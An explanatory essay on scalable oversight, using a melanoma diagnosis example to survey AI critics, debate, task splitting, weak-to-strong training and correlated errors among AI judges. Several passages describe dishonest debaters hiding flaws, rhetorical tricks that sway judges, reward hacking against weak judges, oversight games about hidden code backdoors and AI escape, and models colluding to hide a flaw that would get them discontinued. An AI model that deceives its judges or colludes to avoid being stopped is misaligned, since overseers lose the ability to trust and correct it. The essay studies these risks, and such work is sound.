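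The law gives doctors the least help when the AI recommends something unusual. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen considered an AI that recommends a much higher dose of a cancer drug than doctors normally give. A doctor who gives the normal dose is unlikely to be liable, even if the higher one would have saved the patient, but a doctor who follows the AI and harms the patient may well be. The legally safest course is therefore to use the AI only to confirm what the doctor would have done anyway, which gives up the benefit of a better system whenever its recommendation differs from the doctor's. If following such systems becomes part of the accepted standard of care, the doctor who refuses to give the higher dose will instead have to justify that choice, and may have no way of checking whether the AI is right.

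## Checking a system that is better than its checker

People usually check a colleague's answer by working through the problem again and comparing results. This works badly when the answer comes from an AI that is right more often than the reviewer. Suppose the AI is right in 95% of cases and the reviewer in 80%, their errors are unrelated, and each case has only two possible answers. They will disagree on 230 of 1,000 cases, and the AI will be right in 190 of those. A disagreement therefore usually means that the reviewer has made a mistake, and redoing the work does not show which 40 disagreements are due to the AI's errors.

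Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people judge the work of systems more capable than themselves, usually with help from other AI. Most of the research is about training LLMs. Developers often reward a model for answers that people prefer, so if people cannot tell a right answer from one that only looks right, the training rewards both. A doctor who has to approve an AI's diagnosis of a patient faces the same difficulty.

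### What a weaker checker can still check

In a hypothetical case, a dermatologist has sampled a mole on a woman's shoulder, and an AI system that reads scanned tissue slides classifies it as melanoma. The pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue, thinks it is a Spitz naevus, a harmless mole that can look very similar under the microscope. The AI has been right more often than the pathologist on past slides.

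Some of an AI's claims can be checked against later evidence. If an AI calls a mammogram suspicious, a biopsy usually shows within days or weeks whether there is a cancer. The woman's slide is harder to check because it already comes from a biopsy. If a surgeon removes the mole with a wide margin of skin and she stays healthy, the operation may have cured a cancer, or there may never have been one. If the surgeon leaves it and a melanoma spreads, her doctors learn too late to help her that the AI was right.

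Other claims are easier to check than to produce. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but they can quickly confirm that 89 and 97 do. Similarly, the AI may have searched hundreds of thousands of cells to find one dividing deep in the mole, a warning sign of melanoma, but the pathologist only has to look at the marked cell. An AI's all-clear is harder to check than its alert, partly because the pathologist would have to repeat the whole search to confirm that no deep cell is dividing.

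A long treatment plan may be hard to check, and later events may not show whether it was right. Suppose the woman has a melanoma that has spread, and an AI proposes two years of drugs, scans and possible operations. Nobody will learn how she would have done on a different plan. Judging the plan takes about as much expertise as writing it, and her doctors may disagree about how much suffering from side effects is worth accepting for a small chance of longer life. They can still check parts of the plan, such as a dose or a drug interaction. Most methods of scalable oversight try to break a hard question into parts that people can check.

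### Questioning the system and criticising its answer

The pathologist could begin by questioning the AI. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with an unreliable model answered hard questions better than either they or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right if they continued the conversation beyond one exchange. Some of the benefit may have come from people answering the questions they already knew and copying the model on the rest, which no longer helps once the model knows everything the person knows.

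Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 192 people and an LLM that was right 75% of the time. Each person answered four questions, one each on medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's own answer was wrong on exactly one of the four. People were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards, so they would have done better by copying its answer every time. They corrected the model in 72 of the 192 cases where it was wrong, but ended up with a wrong answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where it was right. In 20 of the 72 corrections, the model had itself changed its answer during the conversation.

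Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They were right more often when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Another approach is to have a second model criticise the first. The critic receives the slide and the AI's report, and lists specific faults with their locations. In the woman's case, the list might include two cells that the AI counted as dividing but the critic classifies as dying. The pathologist looks at those two cells, decides whether the critic is right, and accepts or rejects the report. This assumes that the critic finds the important faults and that the pathologist can recognise a real fault once it is pointed out. It fails if nobody can point to the error,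 for example because the AI misjudged the overall weight of many small features.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained LLMs to criticize code written by other LLMs. For naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The models also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone but reported fewer false ones, so the people helped mainly by dismissing false reports.

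False objections matter more as the diagnostic AI gets better. Suppose a critic finds a real fault in 80% of wrong reports and wrongly reports one in 20% of correct ones. If the AI is wrong on 50 of 1,000 slides, the pathologist receives 40 sound objections and 190 false ones. As in any review of an accurate system, a pathologist who accepts too many false objections will do more harm than good.

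### Two models argue before a judge

In debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides which is right. One copy must argue that the woman has a melanoma, and the other that the mole is harmless. Each can see the slide and the other's arguments. The first points to three dividing cells deep in the mole, and the second replies that two of them are dying. The pathologist judging the debate can now look at those two cells instead of assessing the whole slide. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes this narrowing as how a debate reaches a claim that is easy to verify.

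Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Chess shows why it might work. Nobody can examine every possible continuation of a position to find out who is winning, but if two perfect players finish the game, a beginner can see who is checkmated. Irving and his co-authors argued by analogy that a judge who can check only short arguments could, with perfect debaters, settle any problem in the class PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a reasonable amount of memory, but it may take enormously long.

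The theory assumes that an honest debater can find and expose the flaw in any false argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that in the original version the computation this takes could grow exponentially with the length of the problem. They designed versions in which the honest debater needs only a feasible amount, even if the dishonest debater can compute far more. Their proof covers ideal debaters and does not show that a tired pathologist will pick the right side.

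A dishonest debater may also hide a flaw where nobody can find it. It could derive the conclusion "harmless" from 200 measurements of the slide, one of which is wrong. Its opponent may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which measurement is wrong, and the pathologist has no time to check all 200. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites later theoretical work on when a debate stays reliable despite such arguments.

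Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, carried out one of the most direct tests with human judges. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. People chose between two statements, read one debate and chose again. The researchers selected the judges so that about half began with a mistaken view of the general topic. For comparison, other people questioned a single copy of the model that argued for one assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. LLMs also served as judges:

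| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement among people who read a debate was statistically significant, but their final accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 judges being right at the end, and with so few judges the true figure could be anywhere from about 47% to 68%. Since the judges started below 50%, some of the gain could also have come from debates that led them to drop a wrong belief and guess.

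Combining several judges' votes, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve it further. Judges who reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 after reading the arguments were right 74% of the time, so a service could use confident verdicts and set the others aside. A threshold of 85 would keep only 28% of the verdicts, with an accuracy of 75%.

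The LLM judges' results are a problem for developers who want cheap automated judges. Debate helped GPT-5.2, seriously misled the small Gemma model, and may have misled Claude Sonnet 4, though Sonnet's decline could be due to chance. The smaller models have the largest gap between judge and debater, which is the situation debate is meant for.

*AI safety via debate* assumed that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks can overcome the honest side's advantage. Each of 369 people read a debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgement, by framing the case early, adding length,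 using jargon or committing a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong.

Two features of the experiment may have made the tricks look more effective than they would be in a real debate. Liu and colleagues kept the other side's text unchanged, so the opponent could not object to the trick. They also kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one LLM judge. But they tried only four kinds of trick, and a model rewarded for winning could discover better ones over millions of debates. A pathologist would probably be less impressed by medical jargon than a layperson would, but pathologists can also be swayed by the first interpretation they hear.

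Evidence from health questions is thinner. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with a single adviser for people judging claims about COVID-19, and debate helped. Experts had already checked the 121 claims against scientific articles. Debaters could cite published findings on these claims, but the woman's pathologist may not have such findings to rely on.

Developers can also use the judge's verdict as a reward in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate used this way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model writes a solution, another criticises it, and the first replies before a judge decides. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task properly. According to Carro and colleagues, this study gave the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking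 compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's verdicts. They also cite an experiment in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters still learned to exploit the weaker judge. Debate may therefore make a judge harder to fool but still unsafe to rely on.

### Splitting the question into parts

A reviewer who cannot answer a question may be able to answer the smaller questions that it depends on. For the woman's slide, someone splits "Is this a melanoma?" into narrower questions, such as whether the mole is symmetrical, whether its cells get smaller with depth, and how many deep cells are dividing. People or trusted models answer these separately, and a rule combines the answers into a diagnosis. If a question is still too hard, it can be split again. Two proposals from 2018, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, extend this by training a model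 on the combined answers and using it to help people with harder questions.

Small errors can add up. If the answer to each of ten questions has a 97% chance of being right, all ten are right only about 74% of the time, though not every error changes the diagnosis. The rule for combining the answers may also be wrong, even if every answer is right. A more basic problem is that some skill may not divide into parts. If the AI outperforms the pathologist because it responds to a faint texture across the whole slide, the list of questions leaves out what made it better.

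Fact-checking is better suited to splitting. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built an AI that breaks a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, and gives a verdict. They tested it on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The AI judged about 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with about 75.1% for individual people and about 80.6% for majority votes among them.

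The researchers then let the AI decide most sentences and gave people the 280 it was least confident about. On those, the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, while the AI was right 60.5% of the time. This arrangement raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Giving the people quotations the AI had found raised it to 91.3%, so people and AI together did better than either alone.

Different people working on the uncertain sentences saw different parts of the AI's output. Among those who saw only the search results and quotations, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right and did not fall when it was wrong. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts reached 84–86% accuracy when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. One group saw two opposing sets of reasoning and verdicts, much as in a single-round debate,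 and did no better than unaided people. The quotations seem to have worked because people could check them against a source outside the model.

The benefit disappeared as the same pool of people gained practice. Their individual accuracy without help rose to 82.7% on the full set, and quotations then no longer improved their work on the uncertain sentences. Seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made that work worse. Jain and colleagues measured accuracy against labels from careful human raters, so they could not count errors those raters had missed. When experts disagree about a slide, there may be no such labels and no web page to quote.

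Sometimes specialists can rule out answers even though none of them can give the right one. Suppose a tissue sample could be any of five rare tumours. A lymphoma specialist may be certain only that it is not a lymphoma. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such judgements to measure an AI's accuracy. If there are K possible answers and specialists rule out one wrong answer chosen at random in each case, an AI that is wrong has a 1 in K − 1 chance of having picked the answer they rule out. Its accuracy is therefore

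accuracy = 1 − (K − 1)q

where q is the share of cases in which the AI gave the answer that the specialists ruled out. With five possible tumours and q = 4%, the AI's accuracy is 84%. A hospital could estimate this without knowing the correct diagnosis for a single patient. But the estimate does not tell the doctors which of the remaining answers are wrong, and it is too high if the specialists tend to rule out tumours that the AI would never have suggested.

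### Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

In another method, the pathologist labels thousands of other slides as melanoma or harmless, and no one has to check the disputed one. Developers use these labels, which include some mistakes, to train a strong model that has already learned a great deal from other images and texts. If the mistakes are scattered, the easiest pattern for the model to learn may be the real difference between melanoma and harmless moles. The model could then be right about slides that the pathologist would get wrong. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation.

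Training a model on human labels fails if the labelers' mistakes follow a pattern. A pathologist who always calls a certain kind of melanoma harmless will teach the model to do the same. The model may also learn to predict what the pathologist would say instead of reporting what it can detect, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human supervisor with a small model and trained a large one on its labels. They measured success by how much of the gap the large model closed:

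share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here the student is the large model trained on the weak labels, and the ceiling is its accuracy when trained on correct ones. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%, training has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. In the best-known result, GPT-4 learned language tasks from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a model four years older, and performed at about the level of GPT-3.5. To achieve this, the researchers added a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even where these contradicted the labels. This helps when the student is right, but it could also make a model's mistakes harder to correct.

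*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explains how a student that is right 60% of the time can learn from a teacher that is right 70% of the time and reach 75%. This is possible because their knowledge differs and the student can combine the two. A teacher that resembles the student has less to add. However, the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes large gains from this kind of training as difficult to achieve.

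Weak labels have not always worked well on medical images. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) used BiomedCLIP, a general biomedical model, to label skin lesions as malignant or benign, and only 64.7% of its labels were correct. Networks that learned mostly from these labels levelled off at an AUC of 0.584, below BiomedCLIP's 0.615. This shows that a student network needs good knowledge of its own to do better than poor labels, but it was not a full test of weak-to-strong training because the networks were not clearly more capable than BiomedCLIP.

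### Errors that models share

Critics, debaters and AI judges help less if they make the same mistakes as the system under review. If they and the system were all trained on slides from laboratories that mislabelled one kind of melanoma as benign, the critic would find nothing wrong with a false all-clear. In a debate, one model would still have to argue for melanoma, but it might fail to identify the features that support that diagnosis.

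*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models on two large collections of test results. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection and 60% in the other, at least about twice the rate expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. This is a problem for oversight because developers would naturally choose accurate models as checkers.

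Buying from different companies is only a partial remedy. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the three pairs, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A correlation of 0 would mean the errors were unrelated, and 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly. The study did not test diagnoses, but models trained on similar text may well share medical misconceptions too.

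Adding more AI judges to a panel helps little if their errors are closely correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations of about 0.66 to 0.71 in panels from one family of models and at least 0.94 in panels from another. By a standard formula, n judges with an error correlation of r are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and nine with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to barely more than one. Nine people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to about 3.5.

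Discussion among similar models can make this worse. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, a judge that was outnumbered but right gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while an outnumbered judge that was wrong adopted the correct answer only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, the pattern was reversed. A hospital that uses several AI checkers would do better to collect their answers separately than to have copies of one model agree on a verdict. It should also check how often the checkers fail on the same patients.

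### What happens as the gap grows

A method that works with a slightly better system may fail with a much better one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this by having LLMs of different ability play four games against each other. In each game, an overseer tries to catch or judge an opponent that is trying to get past it. The researchers rated the models with Elo scores, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

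chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

G is the overseer's rating at the game and H is the opponent's. If the two ratings are equal, the overseer wins half the time, and if the opponent's is 400 points higher, the overseer wins about one game in 11.

General capability can help a model more in some games than in others, so Engels and colleagues compared each model's game ratings with its general rating, which came from a public website where people vote for the better of two answers. In debate, more capable models were better judges but not more persuasive debaters, which favours oversight. In a game about hiding malicious functions in code, greater capability helped the side hiding them more than the side looking for them, mainly because more capable models more often produced code that worked. Their working code was no harder to catch.

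Engels and colleagues also considered a chain in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. This keeps each gap small, but every step has to succeed. Three steps that each work 90% of the time all work only 73% of the time. Using the number of steps that gave the best result for each game, they estimated the chance of success when the final system is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability:

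| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the player secretly eliminating others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find a hidden malicious function | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate appears to be far ahead largely because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. At this gap, the judge's effort adds an estimated benefit of less than two percentage points. The chances of success are even lower when the gap is larger.

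These figures are extrapolated from simple games in which the researchers had instructed the opponents to deceive, so they are a poor guide to the error rate a hospital should expect. The trend is more informative, and it fits earlier work by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, which *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises as finding that weak judges fail when the gap becomes too large. A hospital that upgrades its AI every year but keeps the same reviewers and checking tools widens the gap with each upgrade.

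### Hidden information and missing knowledge

To test any of these methods, researchers need a question that the judge cannot answer alone, but they must know the right answer themselves to mark the judge's verdict. They could not mark it if only the system knew the answer, so they usually hide information from the judge instead. For example, the debaters can read a long story, while the judge sees only a question about it and whatever the debaters quote.

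The first debate experiment already worked this way. Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits, and the judge was a small program that saw only the few pixels the debaters revealed. With six pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had LLMs debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had also found debate better than a single adviser when the story was hidden from the judge.

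Debate helped less when no text was hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that debate under those conditions did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly. Carro and colleagues also hid no text, relying instead on the gap in knowledge between an expert model and people who did not know the subject. Their human judges improved, but ended far below the 88% in Khan's experiment. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but hiding text probably makes debate look more effective than it would otherwise be.

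A passage quoted from a hidden story is unusually good evidence because the judge understands it immediately and the experimenters can guarantee that the quotation is real. An honest debater often needs just one such passage to win. A debate could help in the same way if the woman's pathologist had overlooked a line in her medical record. Pointing out a dividing cell that the pathologist had missed is similar, since the pathologist already knows what such a cell looks like.

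The AI may instead have learned from 100,000 old slides that a combination of faint textures often comes before a melanoma spreads. No pathologist has a name for the combination or knows why it matters. The debater for melanoma could mark the textures, but the pathologist couldn't judge from the slide whether they were a warning sign. Only the records of earlier patients could help, as with a high score on a clean-looking mammogram. They might show, for instance, that the cancer had spread in 300 of the 400 patients with the same combination.

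Experiments with lay judges and expert questions are similarly limited because they test knowledge that some people already have. Recchia's participants did not know the law of evidence, but lawyers do, and the models had been trained on lawyers' writing. GPT-4's training text probably also included many discussions of questions like those in the weak-to-strong language tasks, so the weak supervisor's labels may only have had to indicate which existing knowledge to use. Nobody knows whether such labels would bring out an ability that a model had developed without any human example.

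In these experiments, researchers also assigned the models opposing sides, and each model argued for its own. Engels and colleagues warn that more advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. For instance, two copies of the same system could both avoid mentioning a flaw that would lead the hospital to stop using them. A pathologist who saw only their arguments would not know that anything was missing.

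Medicine could provide a harder test, because later events sometimes reveal what no doctor could have seen in an image. Researchers could choose mammograms of women who developed interval cancers in which radiologists see nothing even in retrospect, and mix them with images from women who stayed healthy. Two models would debate each image before a radiologist who did not know the outcome, and the researchers would compare the radiologists' verdicts with what happened to the women. If the radiologists did better with the debates than by following the AI's score, the arguments would have helped them judge something that no human reader could see. None of the experiments described here tried this.
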